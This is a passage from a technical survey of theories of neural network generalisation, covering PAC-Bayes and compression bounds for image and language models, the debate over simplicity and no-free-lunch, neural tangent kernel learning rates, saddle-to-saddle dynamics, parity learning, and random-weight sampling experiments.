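Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 nats per example lower than a simple one's, and a λ higher by 10. The complex solution overtakes the simple one when 0.001n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens after about 117,000 examples. Before that, the simple solution's lead grows to a maximum of 82 nats at 10,000 examples and then shrinks. At 100,000 examples it is still 15 nats, or odds of more than three million to one, but by 130,000 the complex solution leads by 12 nats. If the complexity penalty were a fixed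 number of bits, as in the two-part codes, the simple solution's lead would shrink steadily from the start.

The prior on the weights hardly affects this calculation, because as long as it is positive and smooth around both solutions, it changes the totals only by a constant. However, the formula is a limited account of real networks. It omits smaller terms and holds only for large n, and it describes a learner that averages over all weight settings, which gradient descent does not do.

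### A bound for every hypothesis at once

Statistical learning theory deals with a different question, namely how far good results on the training data can mislead. (Authors shorten both "statistical learning theory" and "singular learning theory" to SLT, although they are separate theories.)

Choose one hypothesis before seeing any data, and test it on m independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality states that its true error rate exceeds its measured error rate by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). A learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, though, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. The proof that Wilson gives deals with this by dividing a total risk of failure, δ, among the hypotheses in proportion to their prior P(h). Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives

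true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m].

The separate probabilities of failure add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for all hypotheses at once, and the learner may pick any of them by any method.

If the training error is zero, a sharper version is available. A hypothesis with true error e gets all m examples right with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δP(h) gives

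true error ≤ 1 − exp[−(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / m].

The table uses m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a prior of 2⁻ᵇ for a hypothesis of b bits.

| Description length, bits | Margin added to training error | Bound if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 | over 99.99% |

The bound for the million-bit hypothesis is vacuous, meaning it does not guarantee better accuracy than guessing, though the hypothesis's true error may still be low. With about 50 million examples, the bound's margin would also fall to 0.083, because the data needed for a given margin grow in proportion to the description length.

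These bounds handle the random-label experiment correctly, but the bounds based on capacity do not. Ten classes and 50,000 images allow 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ labellings. Any prior must divide a total weight of 1 among them, so a network that has memorised a typical random labelling has a prior weight of at most about 10⁻⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰. With that weight, the zero-error formula gives a bound of 90%, which is exactly the error of random guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues later proposed that any good measure of generalisation must distinguish real labels from random ones, and Wilson points out that the prior-weighted bounds pass this test, unlike the VC dimension.

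### PAC-Bayes and compression

To apply the bound to a trained network, someone has to assign the network a prior probability. Wilson describes a simple recipe. Train the network by any method, measure its training error, compress the stored weights and count the bits, C. A prior that favours short files then gives

ln 1/P ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C,

where the last term covers the cost of marking where the file ends. The architecture and the program that loads the weights cost nothing, because both were fixed before the data arrived. The network need not have trained under this prior. If it did not, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

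An ordinary weight file is far too long to give a useful bound. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) still obtained one for CIFAR10, showing with at least 95% probability that a model with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6%. The zero-error formula implies that even a network that made no training mistakes would have to fit into about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes, to get that bound. They got such short descriptions by training only a small vector of numbers, which a fixed random projection spreads over all the weights. The file then stores the vector and the random seed instead of the weights.

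PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, reduce the complexity penalty further. They apply to a learner that draws its hypothesis at random from a distribution Q instead of choosing a single one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how much more specific Q is than the prior P, replaces ln 1/P(h) as the penalty. If 2⁹⁰⁰ of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely weight settings work well, the penalty is 1,000 bits for choosing one particular setting but only 100 bits for drawing at random from all the good ones.

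A PAC-Bayes bound, like the Occam factor, penalises a solution less when a larger volume of weight settings produces it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) uses a version of the bound in which the penalty depends directly on the marginal likelihood, so the evidence used to rank models in Bayesian comparison also bounds their error on new data.

### Bounds for language models

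Language models were harder to bound because neighbouring tokens (the words and word fragments that a model predicts) are not independent, and the log loss has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one example and mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which caps the loss on any token at log₂(V/α) bits. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including a model with more than 800 million parameters. But a data set has far fewer documents than tokens, so the models needed extreme compression, and the ones with the best bounds produced ungrammatical text.

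Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then counted every token as an example, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one for dependent sequences. With billions of tokens in the denominator, they could bound ordinary pretrained models after only reducing the precision of the weights. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT2 on 9 billion tokens and for Meta's LLaMA2, at 2 bits per weight, on 1.2 trillion. The last column is for how often the next token the model rates most probable is wrong.

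| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Loss from guessing | Bound on top-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.82% |
| GPT2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.19% |
| GPT2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26% |

All of these bounds are much better than random guessing, and they reflect more than simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict from a table of how often each token follows the last few. The best chain, using one previous token, reached 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4, while a GPT2 limited to the same four tokens got 7.9. A network can store longer dependencies in much less space than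 a table.

The guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the training data, with the next token drawn afresh, and does not extend to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity they bound still tracks a model's usefulness. When they estimated it for GPT2 models of several sizes, it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity is meaningful, but it comes from a few related models and is not part of the theorem.

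The table also shows that, within each family, the larger model has the worse bound. This complicates Wilson's claim that recent bounds get tighter as models grow because larger networks compress better. At a fixed precision, ten times as many weights make the file about ten times longer and the complexity term about three times larger, and the larger model's better fit does not offset this increase.

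Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtain the favourable trend by letting the data grow with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound also improves on the square root. When the loss varies little from token to token, the charge is close to

(ln 1/P) / D, times a constant,

where D is the number of tokens. Dividing the description length by the number of tokens gives a smaller figure than taking the square root of that ratio, as long as the ratio is below one. For a typical model at 3 bits per weight, their rough estimate puts the gap between training loss and expected loss at no more than 1.8 nats per token, with a training loss of around 2. The ratio of weights to tokens stays fixed in this regime, so the gap shrinks only because larger models vary less in their loss and tolerate coarser storage. They explain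 the coarser storage by showing that the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its number of weights.

Compression removes some learned patterns sooner than others. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and, separately, on random sequences of the same numbers. As they stored the weights more and more coarsely, accuracy fell much sooner on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones. The models had learned both kinds of sequence during training, so here compression removed incompressible patterns that the models had already learned.

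### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Wilson thinks the bounds resolve most of the puzzle. If a flexible learner with a soft preference for simplicity finds a function that fits the data and compresses well, the theorem guarantees good generalisation. He relies on Goldblum and colleagues (2024) for evidence that both neural networks and real-world data lean towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Their results include bounds for networks designed for images but applied to tabular data.

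Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the theorems concern simple classes of models, and that nothing comparable exists for simple individual models. In the central classical result, training error is a reliable guide to true error for every member of a class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The individual members can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a list might contain 1,000 functions that each need a million bits to write out, with a prior of 1/1,000 on each. With 50,000 examples, the margin is 0.01, much smaller than the 0.083 for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits. This bound depends on the list being short and written before anyone saw the data.

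The proof of the prior-weighted bound uses only the fact that the weights add up to at most 1, so any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound. If a short rule and a million-bit rule exchanged weights, the million-bit rule would get the small margin. Short descriptions enter the argument because fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ hypotheses have descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, which makes them a small class. Sterkenburg and colleagues accordingly note that Wilson's theorem is a textbook bound for trading fit against the complexity of a class.

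Suppose, for example, that a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Under a prior that gives all such prompts equal probability, each takes 312 bits to encode. With 100 test questions, the margin is then 1.05, which is vacuous. Under a prior that expects ordinary English, a sensible prompt of the same length might take only 60 bits, for a margin of 0.47. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the general point that an informative prior tightens the bound if it captures the structure of the data.

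The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that no prior helps everywhere. On average over all 2¹²⁸ yes/no rules on seven binary inputs, any learner that has seen 64 of the 128 rows of the truth table gets half of the others wrong, or a quarter of the whole table. For every learner, including one that prefers simple rules, there is therefore some rule on which it does at least that badly, even though another learner whose prior favours that rule would get everything right.

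The bound is consistent with this. With 64 randomly drawn examples and no training errors, a rule with prior 2⁻²⁰ has a guaranteed error of at most 23%. Under a uniform prior the figure is 76%, which is worse than random guessing. But under any prior, at most 2²⁰ rules can have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or more, or one in 3 × 10³² of all the rules. If the true rule were drawn uniformly at random, the 23% bound would almost never apply.

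Wilson answers that the functions to be learned are not drawn uniformly in the real world. That is surely right, and it is an assumption about the world, which Sterkenburg and colleagues say his explanation needs. Sterkenburg, writing alone, adds that the exact content of a no-free-lunch theorem depends on what counts as successful learning, and that weak enough standards allow a free lunch. The classical theory offers a guarantee of roughly this kind, because a learner with a small function class will probably come close to the best function in the class, however bad that function is.

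However, Sterkenburg and colleagues overstate the contrast. They define good generalisation as a small gap between training error and true error, and there is a theorem that guarantees this for individual models. Once the coding language is fixed, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a small gap on data from any source. They discuss such compression bounds in a footnote and object that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible. But small classes have a corresponding weakness. A small class guarantees a small gap, not a low error, so it is useful only if it happens to contain a good function. In both cases the theorem bounds only the gap, and a good fit depends on an assumption about the problem.

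Wilson's position also has weaknesses. He treats the extra code length from switching coding languages, typically some kilobytes at most, as negligible, but for CIFAR10 the whole network has to fit into about 1.6 kilobytes. Noisy labels are a more serious problem. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong at random and a network fits all of them, recording which labels are wrong and their incorrect values takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 examples. This alone raises the zero-error bound to 42%. More data cannot help, because every new batch contains more wrong labels to memorise. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain more generally that, on equally noisy new data, a network with no training errors must have a true error of at least the noise rate, so the gap between training error and true error can never vanish. The bound correctly rises with the noise, but it doesn't explain why networks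 that memorise some noise still predict as well as they do.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to defend the assumption itself. The first is to posit that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is to point out that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The third is to argue case by case, as Batterman and Woodward (2025) do for photographs, whose statistics follow power laws that suit deep networks. Only the third approach produces claims specific enough to fail. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues (2025) report such a failure for tabular data, to which the simplicity bias of standard networks is poorly matched, although it is close to ideal for classifying images.

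## Theory of what gradient descent learns early, late or never

Solomonoff's prior, Bayesian evidence and the generalisation bounds concern which hypothesis a learner should prefer once it has the data, but they don't describe how a network reaches a hypothesis. Training stops after a finite number of gradient steps, and the final network lacks any pattern not learned in those steps, even one that would have fitted the data well. For a few simplified networks, an exact theory gives the speed at which training learns each part of a pattern.

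### One rate for each component

Take a network that trains on squared error, and suppose its weights move so little that the output responds to them linearly. A step that corrects the output on one training example x′ also changes the output on every other example x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) (∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ),

where f is the network's output and the θⱼ are its weights. K is large when the same weights influence both outputs. It goes by the name of neural tangent kernel.

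Suppose there are two similar training examples, and K is 1 between each example and itself and 0.9 between the two. If the network's output is too low by 1 on both, correcting each example also helps correct the other, and a step at learning rate η removes η × (1 + 0.9) of the error. If the output is too low by 1 on one and too high by 1 on the other, the corrections nearly cancel, and a step removes only η × (1 − 0.9). The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common at a rate of 1.9 and the difference between them at a rate of 0.1.

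For any number of examples, the table of K values has a set of error patterns, its eigenvectors, that a step shrinks without changing their shape. Each has its own rate, the eigenvalue λ. The target splits into these components, and after t steps

error left in a component = error at the start × e^(−ηλt).

(The exact factor per step is 1 − ηλ, which is almost the same when ηλ is small.) The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

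| Eigenvalue | Steps to remove 99% of the error | Error left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | practically none |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 460,000 | 90% |
| 0 | never | 100% |

In 10,000 steps, gradient descent learns the component with eigenvalue 0.01 late and does not reach the one with eigenvalue 0.0001. Training a hundred times as long would recover it. Gradient descent never learns a component with eigenvalue zero, however long it runs, at least while the linear description holds.

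This recovery differs from the Bayesian one, in which a complex hypothesis becomes more probable relative to a simpler one with every example that it predicts better. Here gradient descent fits more of a component with every step, at a rate that does not depend on how large the component is or how much it would improve the fit. If the loss is an average over examples, more examples of the same kind leave the eigenvalues roughly unchanged.

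Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the linear description becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, because K then stays constant during training. They also proved that K has no zero eigenvalues for inputs on a sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function (the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies) is not a polynomial. In the infinite-width limit, the network therefore eventually fits all of the training data, although it fits some components very slowly. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components, which may be mostly noise.

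### Why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues

A network processes neighbouring inputs in nearly the same way, so correcting its output for one also changes its output for the others. These changes add up if the target varies slowly, because neighbours then need the same correction, but cancel if it oscillates and neighbours need opposite corrections.

The calculation is simplest for inputs spread evenly around a circle. For a standard network, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and each wave's eigenvalue measures how much of that frequency K contains. K is a fairly smooth function of the angle, so it contains little of the high frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency, for networks with one hidden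 layer of ReLU units. These units leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. A wave of frequency 20 should therefore take about four times as many steps to learn as one of frequency 10, and the training times measured in the paper roughly agree with this prediction.

The slowdown is much worse with more input dimensions. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) reports that, on a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of such a network at frequency k fall as k⁻ᵈ, so in ten dimensions doubling the frequency multiplies the number of steps by about 1,000. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) adds that the number of steps also rises as the data get sparser. Depth helps only at low frequencies. Deep networks, unlike shallow ones, should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, but at high frequencies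 learning slows as steeply with frequency in deep networks as in shallow ones.

A small change in the architecture can turn a late pattern into an excluded one. Most networks add an adjustable constant, called a bias term, to the input of each unit. Without it, a ReLU unit computes

max(0, w·x) = ½ w·x + ½ |w·x|.

The first part is linear in x, and the second has the same value at x and −x. Any sum of such units is therefore a linear function plus a function that has equal values at opposite points on the circle. A wave with an odd frequency of 3 or higher changes sign between opposite points and is not linear, so no setting of the weights can produce it. These waves all have eigenvalue zero, and in the 2019 experiments networks without bias terms could not even fit training labels that came from them. Adding bias terms makes every eigenvalue positive.

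The order of learning is a property of common architectures rather than of gradient descent in general. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) calculated the eigenvalues for binary inputs and concluded that the preference for simple functions does not hold for every architecture.

### Which perfect fit gradient descent chooses

When many weight settings fit the data perfectly, gradient descent still ends at a particular one. Linear regression shows how. Let a model predict w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and let it have more weights than training examples. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to

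Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, then w is always such a sum as well.

Now take any other perfect fit, w + u. Both fits make the same predictions on the training inputs, so u·xᵢ = 0 for every i. This makes u perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

|w + u|² = |w|² + |u|²,

so w has a smaller norm than any other perfect fit. Nobody added a penalty on the weights. The preference comes from the starting point and from the fact that the data push w only in certain directions.

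Suppose the training set is a single example with inputs (3, 1) and label 10. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at the weights (3, 1), with a squared norm of 10. The weights (0, 10) fit just as well but have a squared norm of 100. If training starts from (1, −3), which also predicts zero for this example, it ends at (4, −2), with a squared norm of 20. The direction (1, −3) has eigenvalue zero, so training never changes the weights' component in that direction.

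A small norm is a measure of simplicity that depends on the units of the inputs. Either input in the example could predict the label alone, but in the fit (3, 1) the larger input supplies 9 of the predicted 10 and the smaller one supplies 1. Changing the smaller input's units so that it also equals 3 would make each supply 5. Once the error reaches zero, so does the gradient, and the smaller input's weight stops growing. This is related to gradient starvation in neural networks.

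A network in the linear regime is a linear regression on the derivatives ∂f/∂θⱼ, so the same proof applies, with distance from the starting weights in place of the norm. If the network's output is zero at the start, the squared distance it must travel to produce a function with components cₖ is

Σₖ cₖ² / λₖ.

A component with eigenvalue 0.0001 carries 10,000 times the penalty of an equally large one with eigenvalue 1. A small eigenvalue makes a component slow to learn and also counts against functions that contain it. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained to convergence, makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which picks the function with the smallest total penalty among those that fit the data.

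### Separate steps in deep linear networks

Real networks also change their internal features during training, which a fixed K cannot describe. The simplest network that learns features in this way has two layers of weights and no activation function. Its output, W₂W₁x, is still linear in x, so the extra layer does not let the network represent any new functions. It does change the training, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other.

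Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for small initial weights and whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs and has a strength s. If a and b are a mode's weights in the two layers, the network has learned an amount u = ab of it, and

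τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is proportional to u itself. While both layers' weights are close to zero, neither gives the other much of a gradient, and almost nothing happens. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is inversely proportional to s, apart from a logarithm. In the table every mode starts at u = 10⁻⁶.

| Strength s | Time to learn 10% of the mode, in units of τ | Time to learn 90% |
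|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 69 |

The network learns almost all of the strongest mode before it visibly starts on the next, so the error falls in steps with a plateau before each. If training stopped at time 20, the network would have learned less than 0.1% of the weakest mode, and the error curve would give no sign that another drop was coming. A one-layer linear network would learn all three modes at the same rate on these data, because whitened inputs have equal eigenvalues, so the order comes entirely from multiplying two layers together.

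If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, one per unit. It never learns the rest, which a wider network would learn later in training.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with tanh units on the same task. Its curves resembled the linear solution, but they thought the resemblance probably depended on the problem. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other network architectures. A plateau occurs near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. They prove that the solution a narrow network converges to also exists in every wider network of the same kind, as a point with zero gradient. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical,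 so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. When training moves from saddle to saddle, the network acts as if it had one unit, then two, and so on. By this measure, a simple function is one that needs few units, which means few kinks in a ReLU network and few attention heads (the components that draw information from other positions) in an attention model.

The reason one unit grows before the others depends on the architecture. In linear networks, it is that the modes in the data differ in strength. In simplified attention models, a unit grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so small differences in the initial weights decide the order. Under dv/dt = v², for example, two units that start at 0.010 and 0.008 reach 1 and 0.038 by time 99. These two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Adding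 units shortened the plateaus in linear attention models but hardly affected linear networks. When all the modes were equally strong, a linear network had no plateau after the initial one, while the attention model still had several.

The theory's analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Large random initial weights shorten or remove the plateaus, and tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

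For deeper networks, the best results concern the first plateau. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the best direction out of it is already simple in the deeper layers, in the sense that one pattern of weights dominates. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the plateau lasts for smooth activation functions. If r layers start with weights of a small size ε, the waiting time is proportional to

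- ln(1/ε) / Γ when r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2)) / Γ when r is 3 or more.

With ε = 0.01, the numerator is 4.6 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The stepwise picture does not fully hold here, because several patterns can leave the first plateau together in a network with a single output.

Γ measures how strongly the label correlates with the individual inputs. The theorem requires Γ to be above zero, but it is exactly zero for some simple rules.

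### Parities

The parity of k bits among n is the rule that outputs yes when an odd number of k particular bits are 1. The other n − k bits are irrelevant, and the learner is not given which k bits matter. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of 3 bits and about 10 billion sets of 10.

A partly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. If the learner has two of the three bits right and predicts their parity, the unknown third bit flips half of the answers at random, so the accuracy is 50%. Every other wrong set also gives 50%. A small number of examples is enough to identify the right set, because each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. For 3 bits of 50, 24 examples are enough, with a failure rate of about one in a thousand, and for 10 bits, 43 are enough. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the set quickly. Gradient descent, however,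 works with averages over examples, which contain almost no information about which bits are in the set.

The eigenvalues make this precise for very wide networks. When all input strings are equally likely, each parity is a separate component, and by symmetry all parities of k bits have the same eigenvalue. All the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x). Suppose that average is 1. A 50-bit string has 19,600 parities of 3 bits, so none of them can have an eigenvalue above 1/19,600. It has about 10 billion parities of 10 bits, which limits each of their eigenvalues to about 1 in 10 billion. At a learning rate of 0.1, removing 99% of the error would take at least 900,000 steps for 3 bits and 470 billion for 10.

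A network whose features change can do better. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) analyses the gradient of a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The average gradient for a relevant bit differs slightly in size from that for an irrelevant one, a difference the paper calls a Fourier gap. The table shows exact values from the paper's formula for 51 bits (the formula requires an odd number of bits and an even k). The last column gives the number of examples needed to shrink the random error in the average to the size of the gap.

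| Bits in the parity | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, irrelevant bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 170 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 430,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | 470 billion |

A single gradient step reveals the relevant bits if the batch has enough examples, but with small batches the signal has to build up over many steps.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs to compute the parity of k bits out of n, with k from 2 to 4 and n equal to 10, 20 or 30, using batches of between 1 and 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. In nearly all designs, the error stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This growth is close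 to the theoretical minimum for methods that rely on noisy averages.

Several observations count against the idea that such a curve arises because SGD wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which examples the network then saw. Barak and colleagues also found that the largest change in any single weight grew while the error stayed flat. For an idealised network, they proved that training spends nearly all its time at an error of 49% or more, even though the relevant weights are growing throughout. An observer therefore cannot tell from a flat error curve whether the network is making progress on a pattern or will never learn it.

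These were small cases, and the exponent got worse as n increased. Nobody should expect the same networks to find 10 bits among 50.

### Staircases and leaps

If each bit takes the value +1 or −1, a parity is a product. The parity of three bits is x₁x₂x₃, where the subscripts stand for three unknown positions among d inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared it with another function of the same bits:

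x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The sum contains the parity as its last term, so it takes longer to write down. Methods with fixed features, such as a network in the linear regime, need on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network that changes its features can learn the sum, but not the parity alone, from a number of examples proportional to d.

The additional terms let the network find the three bits one at a time instead of all at once. Only x₁ correlates with the target by itself, so its weights grow first. Once some hidden units respond to x₁, a small weight on x₂ lets them capture part of x₁x₂, which does correlate with the target, so the weight on x₂ gets a gradient. The same thing then happens with x₃.

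Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) generalise this in *SGD learning on neural networks* with a measure called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products and put the products in the most favourable order. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those before it. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps when the leap is 1. The table applies this to 50 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms.

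| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 50 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 50 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2,500 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 125,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 50 |
| product of 10 bits | 10 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Adding the term x₁x₂ to the four-bit parity reduces the estimated number of steps from 125,000 to 50. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on a sum of four products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the products one after another, and the error plateaued before each drop.

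The general formula is still a conjecture, and it allows for rare exceptions where the coefficients happen to cancel. The proof covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. It establishes the sequence of plateaus only when each leap is at least as large as the one before. It is also unclear how much the results depend on fresh examples. Barak and colleagues found that networks with weight decay could learn parities from much smaller data sets by reusing them repeatedly, though often long after they had memorised the training labels.

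The inputs can also provide the stepping stones. If each bit is +1 slightly more often than −1, a parity correlates weakly with its individual bits and Γ is no longer zero. Correlation between successive examples can help too. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports that SGD efficiently learns functions of k bits from a random walk, in which each example differs slightly from the last.

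If two examples differ in only one bit and have different labels, the label must depend on that bit, so the walks in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* carry information that independently drawn examples lack.

Whether a network learns a complex pattern depends on what else is in the data. For example, the parity x₁x₂x₃ is hard to learn alone but easier to learn as part of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

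### Short programs that are hard to learn

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes sparse parity as a simple rule that is difficult to identify from finite data because so much irrelevant variation surrounds it. The rule is simple in that its description is short. Naming 3 relevant inputs out of 50 takes 14 bits and naming 10 takes 33, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to check whether an odd number of those inputs are ones. Going from 3 relevant inputs to 10 therefore adds only 19 bits to the program, but by the leap formula it multiplies the number of training steps by almost a trillion.

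Long programs can be easy to learn. For example, suppose a rule gives each of the 50 inputs its own weight and outputs yes if the weighted total is positive. The rule takes 400 bits to write down at 8 bits per weight, but gradient descent makes progress from the first step because the label correlates with individual inputs.

A learner with Solomonoff's prior would rank these rules in the opposite order. The parity rule saves 1 bit per example over random guessing, so the 10-bit parity would make up for its 33 bits after about 33 examples. A network trained by gradient descent does not learn the same rule in any realistic amount of training, although ten hidden ReLU units are enough to represent it. Ease of training and program length are different kinds of simplicity, so evidence that networks favour one is not yet evidence that they favour the other.

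## Sampling experiments on networks with random weights

Sampling experiments estimate a network's prior over functions, meaning which functions its architecture favours, without any training. Training speed is a poor guide to this prior because gradient descent can be slow to find even a rule with a very short program. The experimenter draws all of the network's weights at random, records which function the network computes, and repeats this many times. The frequency of each function estimates its prior probability, which the experimenter then compares with a measure of the function's complexity.

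### Drawing functions at random

The smallest case is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b come independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Geometry then gives the exact probability of each of the 16 possible rules. Six of them are:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| always yes | 27.7% |
| always no | 27.7% |
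| the first input is 1 | 4.8% |
| neither input is 1 | 4.2% |
| both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| exactly one input is 1 | 0 |

If all the rules were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. The two constant rules account for more than half of the total probability because b contributes to all four answers. This unit cannot produce "exactly one input is 1" with any setting of the weights. "Neither input is 1" is almost three times as likely as "both inputs are 1", although the two rules are about equally long in words, so the prior does not depend on length alone.

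Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran the experiment on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible rules (about 3 × 10³⁸). If all the rules were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In the experiment, some functions came up over and over. Ranked from most to least frequent, they followed Zipf's law:

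P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can only measure probabilities down to about 10⁻¹⁰, which the formula reaches near rank 100 million.

All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of sensitivity to changes in the input. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

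Larger networks can express too many functions to count. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network (a network that applies the same small filters across an image) and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They measured complexity as the share of images with a differently labelled point nearby. The more probable labellings were again simpler.

They also estimated the probability that a random network labels a whole training set correctly. No one could measure this by sampling networks, so they approximated it using the limit of infinite width, where a random network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. On sets of ten MNIST images, which are small enough to check by direct sampling, the approximation agreed closely with the frequencies from ten million random networks.

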